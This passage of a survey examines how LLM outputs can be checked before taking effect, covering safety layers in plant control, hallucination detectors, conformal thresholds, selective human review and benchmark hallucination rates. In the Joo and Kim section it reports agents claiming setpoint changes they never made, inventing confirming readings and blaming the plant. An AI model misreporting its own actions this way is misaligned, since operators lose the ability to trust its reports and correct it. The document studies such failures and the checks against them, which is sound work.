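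An earlier test by Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, shows that much depends on what happens when the checks keep failing. They simulated a clogged pipe in a unit that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth, where the right response was to raise the pump's power. GPT-4o proposed actions, a digital twin simulated them, and a rule-based script accepted or rejected them. With a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right and needed one retry. When it had the plant's simulation code instead, it got 12 right and missed three pump adjustments.

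According to the paper, a safety system will shut the plant down or call for manual intervention if no valid action emerges. But once the retries run out, the published algorithm sends the latest action to the plant, even though that action has just failed validation. This is harmless in a simulation, and a programmer could fix it with one line of code. The case for autonomy depends on that line, however, and an organisation that bought such a system based on its diagram would not see the problem.

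The Autonomous Action Execution framework, described in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), confines the language model more tightly. The model reads plant data and proposes actions, while fixed software verifies and executes them. The software consults the piping and instrumentation diagram, the plant's map of its pipes, valves and sensors. It checks whether the equipment exists, whether it can be operated, whether the action fits the position a valve takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

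Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios, three of them from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulated chemical plant. He wrote 43 proposals to test the checks, which caught every invalid one of the kinds they covered. In 50 further runs, a language model proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of cases, and the checks again caught all those in the covered categories.

This is a good result, but Schall's perfect score applies only to the "covered categories", which are mistakes he had thought of in advance. It gives little indication of how often a real plant would produce other kinds, which the checks could miss. If a model proposes something unsafe in 70 runs out of 100 and the checks stop 99% of those proposals, fewer than one run in 100 ends badly. If the checks stop 90%, seven runs end badly.

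*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) uses an older control-engineering method to coordinate language-model agents. Each feedback loop has its own agent, which controls one quantity, such as a temperature. Selectors settle conflicts between agents by always taking the highest or the lowest request. If a temperature agent requests 40% fan speed and a humidity agent requests 60%, a selector set to take the highest gives 60%, whatever reasons the agents give. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and made a decision every five minutes.

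Nogueira and Skogestad tested their system on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days that mixed several seasons, which suggests a simulation rather than a real barn. The selectors guarantee that conflicts are always resolved the same way, but not that the agents' requests are sensible. If both agents wrongly ask for too little air, the selector passes on the larger request, which is still too low. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried Claude in place of the fixed rules that coordinate the agents, and it is hard to see how the guarantee would fully hold after that change.

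A check can also borrow its facts from the model it is supposed to check. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, combine a language-model planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts series of measurements. They used recorded data from an experimental water-treatment plant and added simulated attacks that pushed up the water level in a tank. When TimesFM predicts an overflow, the planner suggests three ways to drain the tank, each with a drain rate and a duration. The software then adjusts the forecast for each time step *t*:

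while draining: new level = forecast level + rate × (*t* + 1)

afterwards: new level = forecast level + rate × duration

The rate is a negative number, and the software picks the plan with the lowest peak. The system prevented five of 15 breaches, compared with four and two for versions with older forecasting networks. The system carried out no physically invalid actions.

The planner itself supplies the rate used in the formula. Because the rules require a negative rate for a drain, the adjusted level is always below the original forecast, and the check can never show a properly formatted drain command to be harmful. Even if the valve were stuck, the calculation would show the tank emptying. The range limits do usefully stop absurd commands, such as filling a tank that is about to overflow. But TimesFM forecasts only the level without the intervention, not the intervention's effect, so the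 paper overstates the check by calling it "physics-grounded".

### Tests on real equipment

Fewer tests have been run outside simulation, and none of those below took place at a commercial production plant. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their 2025 framework on two small laboratory heater kits, with a fan blowing on one to imitate a fault. GPT-3.5 set the heaters' power to hold a target average temperature. On the real heaters, its average error was 35% larger than that of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. On their digital twin, it was almost three times as large. The paper's abstract describes the performance of the two as similar.

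The language model's errors support the case for specialised models. It sometimes split the power equally between the heaters although one was already hotter, or ignored the heat escaping into the room. In one comparison, its temperature forecast was 3.3 K too high after only 30 seconds. A few lines of conventional code do this arithmetic correctly. In the paper's other experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route from a fault to normal operation on randomly generated maps of up to 25 plant states, given up to five retries. A textbook search algorithm would always find one at the first attempt.

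Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, went further and let language-model agents change setpoints on a live air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. It is a test plant, but it uses commercial equipment, and several research groups use it every day. The plant supplies very dry air to a chamber, and the agents had to raise either the moisture of the air leaving the chamber or the chamber's temperature into a target band.

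Every command went through a fixed safety layer. The layer checked that the run allowed changes to that setpoint, the value was in range, no person had recently intervened, and the change was not too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged it. The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs, and no setpoint changed except through the layer.

The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too big a step. These refusals should not be counted as 25 hallucinations, because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint was available, and 11 of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The agents were proposing reasonable engineering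 changes that they had no permission to make, so a language model can need limits even when it does not hallucinate.

The agents' reports were much worse than their actions. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. In one run, an agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes, yet it described five changes and gave readings to confirm four of them. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it reported that the plant was at fault. With GLM-5.2, a large open model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run were unsupported by the data it had at that point. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model that read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%.

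The safety layer therefore worked as its supporters would hope, but the explanations remained unreliable. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the record of what happened, whatever the agent reports. The log can correct a false report of an action, but not a wrong explanation of why the chamber is too warm, because it doesn't record reasons.

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a diagnostic tool for nuclear plants that also gives reasons for its diagnoses, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. A physics-based program called PRO-AID finds the fault, and GPT-4 only explains it. PRO-AID contains equations that must hold between sensor readings when everything works. For instance, the heat one stream loses in a heat exchanger should match the heat the other gains. If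 the two sides of an equation differ by more than measurement noise, something that equation covers is faulty. Each fault upsets a different set of equations, so PRO-AID can identify the fault by which equations fail.

In a test on the purification loop of a liquid-sodium facility, the operators added a false 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor, according to NEI Magazine. About a minute later several equations stopped balancing, and the pattern matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the sensor, listed the readings involved and explained why the pattern ruled out the other candidates.

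The test used one planted fault in an experimental facility, so it shows that the design can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. An operator can also compare GPT-4's account with PRO-AID's list of failed equations, which is much better than having only the account. The tool is evidence that engineers can separate calculation from language, but it is only indirect evidence for autonomy because it leaves the decision to the operator.

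### Whether anything else can check the answer

The argument for near-autonomous operation holds only if something other than the language model can establish whether an output is correct before it takes effect. This condition is hard to meet in practice. The check needs its own source of facts, which the water-tank calculation lacked, and a written criterion that covers the mistake. In the reactor example, no criterion covered the mix-up with the column.

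Process plants meet the condition unusually well. Sensors measure the state of the equipment, the equations are mostly known, and engineers have written down the limits. Operators can usually reverse a small temperature change, and they see its effect within minutes or hours. Even in these plants, the check does not cover what the operator meant or the explanation given afterwards.

Legal work partly meets the condition. Software can count the days to a deadline and catch invented cases and quotations, but it cannot settle what a precedent supports, and no simulator can show in advance how a judge will respond to a brief. A second language model could give an opinion, but that arrangement did badly with Llama in OperAItor.

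In medicine, repeat prescriptions come fairly close to meeting the condition, because software can check the dose, the other medicines and the laboratory results without relying on the language model. These checks assume that the record is complete, so they will miss a herbal remedy that nobody wrote down. Diagnosis is much further from meeting the condition. For most illnesses, no simulator can project the course of an individual patient's illness as OperAItor projects the behaviour of its reactor, and the right answer may take weeks to emerge or never become certain. InfoQ suggests specialised models for healthcare too, but its examples are allocating hospital resources, scheduling patients and automating clinical workflows, which are mostly problems of organisation.

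Finance looks easier to check than it is because so much of it is numerical. Software can confirm that a report's totals match the accounts, that a payment goes to an approved recipient and that a trade stays within a dealer's limit. But an order for the wrong company's shares can also fall within that limit, just as a command to the wrong controller fell within the temperature range. A valuation depends on assumptions about growth and interest rates that nobody can verify when it is made. A forecasting model can supply better assumptions than a chatbot can, but they are still forecasts that can't be verified at the time.

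Supporters of near-autonomous operation reasonably argue that an organisation does not have to automate a whole profession and can instead narrow a task until there is a reliable way to check it. A clinic can limit the system to renewing a familiar drug at an unchanged dose. A bank can let it match invoices to payments. A law firm could let it handle filing deadlines and citation formats, although clients mostly pay for other work.

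## The case for reviewing only doubtful or dangerous cases

A clinic that automates only the tasks software can fully check must still handle all its other notes, letters and prescriptions. Supporters of selective review would let most of these take effect unread and send the rest to a person. They argue that full review uses professionals' limited attention mostly on outputs that are already right, while full autonomy lets through an unknown number of errors. They conclude that a person should see a case when an error is likely, would cause serious harm, or could not be undone.

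There is some evidence that a small amount of human review can be very effective if it is well targeted. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested the idea on 3,408 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Cheap language models supplied ratings, and a formula chose three of ten aspects of each paper to ask a human about. The result came within 0.013, in mean absolute error, of a human review of all ten. But ratings of papers are partly opinion, so this is little evidence of whether selective review would catch a factual error such as an invented kidney test.

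### When a review is worth its cost

The rule behind selective review is to check an output when

probability of error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

Suppose a wrong prescription renewal costs a clinic $2,000 on average, a doctor catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a review takes $8 of the doctor's time. Review saves money when the probability of error exceeds 8/(2,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%. For an appointment letter in which a mistake costs $40, the threshold is 25%. If the doctor catches only 40% of errors, both thresholds double, because each review catches half as many errors. The cost of an error also depends on whether it can be reversed, and is lower when a pharmacist can still cancel the order.

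*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule to software that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. It assumes that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a person should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. The software is a classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to language models, so a single confidence threshold will be wrong for most kinds of output.

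Unlike the simple rule, their version accounts for the risk that a reviewer will turn a correct output into a wrong one. Escalating a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. In one of their tests, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time for escalation to help.

Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of escalation as dependent on the reviewers' workload, so a case worth escalating on a quiet morning may not be worth escalating when forty others are waiting. Reviewers then need to choose which cases to read first.

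In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers for review by multiplying the risk of error by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Only 144 answers could be reviewed, so at least 60% of the wrong ones had to go unread. Ranking by risk alone and the new ranking both came within a percentage point of that minimum, but the new ranking selected about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with 43 for risk alone.

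This efficiency can leave a whole type of error unreviewed. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type of error, reviewers read none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such answers are hard to repair. The new ranking also left more of the severe errors unread. A law firm that adopted it could correct wrong figures but still go to court with overstated precedents.

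A manager can estimate what errors and reviews cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. The probability of error is much harder to estimate because it differs for every output. Selective review depends on software estimating that probability with at least rough accuracy.

### Agreement among repeated answers

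One way to estimate it is to ask the model the same question several times. If it is guessing, its answers should vary. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "12 March" and "the twelfth of March" count as the same, and calculates the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the question is when a patient last had a kidney test. If all ten answers are "March", the entropy is 0. If five are "March", three are "June" and two are "never", it is about 1.03. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum. The clinic would escalate anything with an entropy above a chosen value.

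Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed a year later that it can detect confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It would have caught the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gave the same wrong answer five times and so received an entropy of zero, the score of a perfectly reliable answer.

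Reviewers can find doubtful cases by checking whether a model's repeated answers disagree, but this misses hallucinations where all the answers agree. Recent figures on how often that happens are discouraging. Researchers at the bank BNY tested 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), they report that all the repeated answers agreed in 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the set, with the highest figure for financial summaries.

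The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On answers from GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

Pawar and colleagues got better results from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. A model may give the same wrong answer ten times, but with less confidence than it would give a correct one. The best method for each set scored between 0.67 and 0.81 on GPT-5.4, but no single method was best on every set. Some hallucinations are both consistent and confident, so neither kind of signal reveals them.

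### Checking claims against a source

If the answer should come from a document, software can check it against that document. The software splits the answer into single claims and finds the most relevant passage for each one. Then an entailment model, a small language model trained to detect whether one text supports another, scores each claim. The claim about the invented kidney test in the clinic's note would get a low score because no passage in the record mentions that test.

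Checking the answer's claims against the document works even when the model repeats its mistake with full confidence. It also takes little computation. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small entailment models matched or beat large language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the check misses retrieval failures and omissions, and a human who compared the answer with the document would miss them too.

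Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six detection methods on the same 600 answers:

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its own claims from 1 to 10 | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | Software compares the claims in five repeated answers | 0.638 |
| Entailment | A small model estimates whether the supplied text supports each claim | 0.584 |
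| Semantic entropy | Software groups five repeated answers by meaning | 0.527 |
| Language model as judge | A separate model counts the supported claims | 0.510 |
| Retrieval plus entailment | Software searches for evidence, then checks each claim against it | 0.454 |

The last three methods are less useful than even these modest scores suggest. They tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the hallucination scores. An organisation without labelled answers would not know to do this. However, the tests used general question sets and very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives reason not to assume that a method works, but it is a poor guide to how well the method works on a current model with good documents.

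Cherif's results on thresholds are more widely useful. The models hallucinated on 93% of the science questions but only 2.5% of the commonsense ones. He tuned thresholds on the science questions and applied them to the commonsense ones, where the F1 was 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging all 200 commonsense answers would have scored about 0.05. A threshold that suits an error-prone task can therefore amount to full review when applied to a reliable one.

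### Trained detectors

Developers can also train a detector on examples that people have labelled as faithful or hallucinated. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a small language model on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a general benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.977 on new examples from the same benchmark but fell to 0.515 on biomedical claims, nearly all of which it labelled as hallucinated.

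Switching to a model that had learned from medical papers and training it on 484 biomedical examples raised the score to 0.808. The test set had only 106 cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop from 0.977 to 0.515 is too large to be chance. A hospital that buys a detector because it scored well on a general benchmark should expect to label several hundred of its own cases before relying on the detector.

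The 0.977 should be treated with some scepticism. ChatGPT was instructed to write the hallucinated answers in HaluEval. When Chundru and Biswas removed the background text that the detector needs for comparison, its F1 on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that the false answers were implausible enough to spot without it. The detector may also have learned how ChatGPT writes deliberate mistakes, which would not help it catch accidental ones. On summaries, where the source matters more, removing it lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73.

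A detector can also examine the model's internal computation. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) uses this approach to look for tool-use errors, such as an invented function name or a wrong value in a command. As a model writes a command, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Noël treats these weights as a network and measures how orderly it is, on the theory that the network becomes disordered when the model errs. The method requires no training, but someone must set its threshold using 50 to 100 labelled commands.

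Noël reports that a single measurement flagged 213 of 217 wrong commands from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and calls such measurements near-perfect detectors. But only 23.6% of the flagged commands were wrong, so the detector must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 commands. Flagging 900 at random would have caught about 195 of the 217. The detector's AUROC was 0.541, where 0.5 is chance. An organisation that adopted this setting would review almost as many commands as under full review.

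A more balanced setting did better. It was tested on 1,000 financial commands, of which Llama got 613 wrong. It caught 528 of these errors, and 81% of its flags were justified. About 348 commands would go ahead unflagged, 85 of them wrong. That 24% error rate is far below the original 61%, but no bank would accept it. Noël also warns that thresholds do not carry over from one model to another, so every model upgrade requires new labelled examples. Customers also cannot use the method on a commercial model if the vendor keeps its attention weights private.

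### Thresholds that bound the error rate

All these methods produce a score, but someone still has to decide what score is too high. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors.

Chen and colleagues describe the procedure for removing false claims from an answer. Suppose a clinic collects 99 past drafts, and experts mark every claim in them as true or false. A scoring tool, such as an entailment model, gives each claim a support score. For each draft, the software finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims, which gives 99 thresholds. If the clinic wants at most 10% of drafts to contain a false claim, it sorts them and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Software then removes every claim in a new draft that scores no higher than this. The guarantee is

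P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 90%

If the new draft is like the other 99, the threshold it would need is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For selective review, the software could send a draft with low-scoring claims to a doctor instead of deleting the claims.

The guarantee holds even with a bad scoring tool, but the drafts may then be of little use. A bad tool raises the threshold until little is left, and an empty draft contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict limits often produced empty or useless answers. With escalation, a bad tool would send nearly everything to the doctor. The guarantee is also an average over all drafts. The clinic could meet it with 95% of routine drafts free of false claims but only half of the unusual ones, if unusual drafts were no more than a tenth of the total.

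The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if the clinic takes on older patients from a care home, or if the vendor updates the model. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee no longer held after such shifts, or when distracting material was added.

The assumption can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied models that see other models' answers before giving their own. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the chance that the guaranteed set of answers included the right one fell from 90% to 74%. A clinic that monitored only incoming questions would have missed this drop. The problem matters for systems in which language models check one another's work.

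Software can test whether new cases differ from the old ones, but these tests are crude. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that standard tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the tasks in which the guarantee had collapsed from those in which it still held.

Similarly, when Yu and colleagues moved their salmon software to ten other river stations, its alarm flagged every case, so the system sent everything to a reviewer. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only on the assumption that reviewers made no mistakes and could handle any number of cases. Falling back on full review is sensible when cases are unfamiliar, if the organisation has kept enough reviewers.

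One possible fix is to give more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new case. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this weighting restored much of the lost reliability on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The weighting presumably helps less when no labelled example is similar to the new case.

### A "zero hallucination" system

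Vendors combine these methods in layers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at FlowX.AI, 2026) describes the company's system for extracting data from documents such as insurance claims. The system retrieves approved text, restricts what the model can do, checks the output, and abstains or escalates when it cannot find a key field in the source. It also logs every step and monitors quality over time.

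Suppose the model extracts a total of €1,234.56 from an invoice. To check that field, the software awards 0.30 if the figure appears in the document, 0.40 if it stands next to a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible amount. The correct figure scores 1. If the model swaps two digits and gives €1,243.56, the score drops to 0.30 and the document goes to a person. A real figure from the wrong line, such as the subtotal, would score about 0.60, so whether a person reviews the document depends on the threshold and on whether the sums still add up.

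The title overstates the paper's results. Răduță and colleagues redefine "zero hallucination" as a property of the whole system, meaning that no hallucination reaches the user unnoticed, but they acknowledge among the limitations that some will still get through. Even in their hypothetical insurance company, the improved system hallucinates at a rate of 0.08, and its correctness of 0.88 is below their target of 0.90.

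Their real test covers only two of the six layers and uses 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection with human labels. About 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. Matching answers against the source had an AUROC of 0.64, and it caught 84% of the hallucinated answers only by flagging about 70% of all answers. Withholding the half with the weakest support raised the share of sound answers among the rest from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of those still contained a hallucination.

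A language model acting as judge did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Cherif measured only 0.51 for the same approach, probably because the models here were stronger and were given the source. Averaging the judge's score with the matching score did slightly worse than the judge's score alone.

Răduță and colleagues deserve credit for publishing that last result, because it weakens their argument. They multiply the layers' miss rates to calculate the share of errors that escape, so two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%. But this holds only if the checks fail independently. If the same confident errors fool both checks, together they still miss 10%. Feldman's three claimed rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* would have had this weakness. Fixed rules on actions, like those in a chemical plant, fail for different reasons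 than a language model does.

### What gets through in 1,000 outputs

A worked example shows how a detector's accuracy affects the people who rely on it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which uses a cheap screening model to decide what a language model should review, works with the same quantities:

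share escalated = error share × detection rate + correct share × false-alarm rate

The share of outputs sent to a person is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. Out of 1,000 outputs, a person reviews 135, of which 40 are wrong and 95 are fine. The other 865 pass without review, and 10 of them are wrong, so the error rate among unread outputs falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

The result gets worse quickly if the detector misses more errors but raises the same number of false alarms:

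| Wrong outputs flagged | Sent to a person | Passed unread | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 135 | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 60% | 125 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 40% | 115 | 885 | 30 (3.4%) |
| 20% | 105 | 895 | 40 (4.5%) |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 45 (5.0%) |

In the last row, the detector flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so it does no better than random selection. Yet the reviewers' workload falls only from 135 to 100. A department that monitors the size of its review queue would see little sign that four times as many errors were getting through.

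The 80% in the first row is optimistic by current standards. If the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors with 10% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.93. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector at 0.85, like the judges on RAGTruth, would catch about 57%. One at 0.75, typical of the best methods on GPT-5.4 in the BNY tests, would catch about 37%. Lowering the threshold until that weaker detector caught 80% would send about 470 of the 1,000 outputs to a person.

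The reviewer will also miss some errors in the flagged outputs. If the reviewer catches three in four, 10 of the 40 flagged errors remain, which brings the total to 20 per 1,000 outputs once unflagged errors are included. Full review at the same catch rate would leave 12 or 13. Under the decision rule, reviewing the other 865 outputs would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 115 times as much as a review. With a detector that flags 40% of errors, that threshold falls to about 39 times. Selective review therefore suits invoices better than prescriptions, unless the detector is very good.

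### Dangerous cases and unseen errors

Escalating dangerous cases is more robust than escalating doubtful ones because it does not require a detector for doubtful outputs. A clinic knows that blood thinners are riskier than skin cream, so it can send every blood-thinner prescription to a doctor, however confident the model seems. As with the kidney-test rule, the software has to read the clinic's records rather than the model's note. If 5% of outputs are wrong on average and an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, review is worth its cost even with a mediocre reviewer. One invented case in a court filing can lose the lawsuit, so a policy of reviewing dangerous filings would cover nearly all of them.

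Selective review also makes its own failures hard to see. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out, the system gets human feedback only on the cases it escalates. If a model makes a mistake with complete confidence, the detector passes it, nobody corrects it, and the detector never receives the example it needs to improve.

The remedy is to also review a random sample of the outputs that passed. This takes more reading than it seems. If 1.2% of the passed outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 contains no errors about 31% of the time. In a sample of 300, a clinic would expect three or four errors with the good detector and about ten with the one that flags only 40%, which is enough to notice the difference. The sample needs to be about the same size whether the system handles 1,000 outputs a month or 100,000, so the check is much easier for a large hospital than for a small practice.

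## How often current systems hallucinate in professional tasks

The example of 1,000 outputs used an assumed error rate of 5%, but published hallucination rates for real models range from under 1% to over 95%. A single model's rate can vary across much of that range. According to AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's own report, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The same model's average hallucination rate was 53.8% on HALLUHARD, a benchmark of harder questions from Fan and colleagues, when it had no web search.

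Two very different published hallucination rates may both be right, because the rate depends on which questions the testers ask and what they divide the number of errors by. A buyer who ignores either can misjudge the rate by a factor of fifty.

### What the errors are divided by

Most testers report hallucination rates as either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain a false claim. The rate per response is higher because a single false claim is enough for the whole response to count. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were false, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

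The same thing happens on a larger scale in a long document. If each of *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, then

share of documents with at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a brief with 30 claims and an error rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Other lengths and error rates give the following shares:

| Claims that are false | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
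|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

To keep 95% of 30-claim documents free of errors, a model could get only about one claim in 585 wrong.

Real errors tend to cluster. For instance, a model may misread one judgment and base five false statements on it. At an error rate of 1%, a 30-claim document contains an average of 0.3 false claims. If false claims always came in fives, only about 6% of documents would contain any, though those documents would be much worse. The 26% estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

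Some tests divide a model's errors by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and says "I don't know" to 30. Its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of those 30 and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. This rate is useful for finding out what a model does when it lacks the answer, but a clinic can't use it to estimate how many false statements to expect.

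The choice of questions matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports how often the model makes any error in a response and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in everyday use. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. This is an improvement, but it is little help in estimating how often Astra would hallucinate when working with a law firm's documents.

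Easy questions lower the measured rate. In a chart of OpenAI's results for the GPT-5 family, the best models had hallucination rates of about 1% or less on three public tests of factual writing when they could browse the web. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests have little left to measure, because their topics are well documented online. They built HALLUHARD for that reason.

### Hard questions with citations

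HALLUHARD, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. The legal questions include bar-exam problems and questions about changes in the law. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, which the models are unlikely to have learned well. Answers need citations in every area except coding.

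A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then splits the answers into single claims and retrieves the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues sampled at most 1,500 claims per model in each of the three cited subjects. In coding, they judged whole responses and failed any that contained an invented package, function or option.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had the lowest average when it could search the web. The table compares it with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the best model without search:

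| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine three per-claim rates with one per-response rate, so they are not strictly a share of either claims or responses. Excluding coding, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 30.6% of claims with search and 71.5% without it.

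Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines. In law, it helped Opus somewhat but did not help GPT-5.2, perhaps because bar-exam questions often depend on well-known rules that the models had already learned.

Search also reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported content, and faulty references are the errors a human checker finds fastest. On research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. GPT-5.2 had about eight content failures for every reference failure with search, compared with fewer than three without it.

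In one of the failed claims, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited exists, and much of the description was correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reviewer who confirmed only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Part of the difficulty was that the models could not open PDF files from their search results, so they often cited papers whose details they could not check. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources more often than GPT, which cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap in unsupported content. If so, some of Claude's advantage would disappear in work where an encyclopaedia is not an acceptable source.

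In the three cited subjects, models hallucinated more often as conversations grew longer. A model's earlier answers, including the wrong ones, remain in its input, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. A lawyer who checks the citations in the first answer therefore needs to check the follow-ups too. In coding, hallucinations became less frequent, because those conversations usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

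Extra reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the rate was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, but the model made more claims when it reasoned longer, so the number of false claims rose.

These rates are probably well above what most professionals would see in routine work, because the questions are deliberately obscure and the demand for citations leads models to give specific details. The automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions, so a rate of 30% could be off by several points. The annotators checked only claims from research answers, so it is unknown whether the judge does as well on court rulings.

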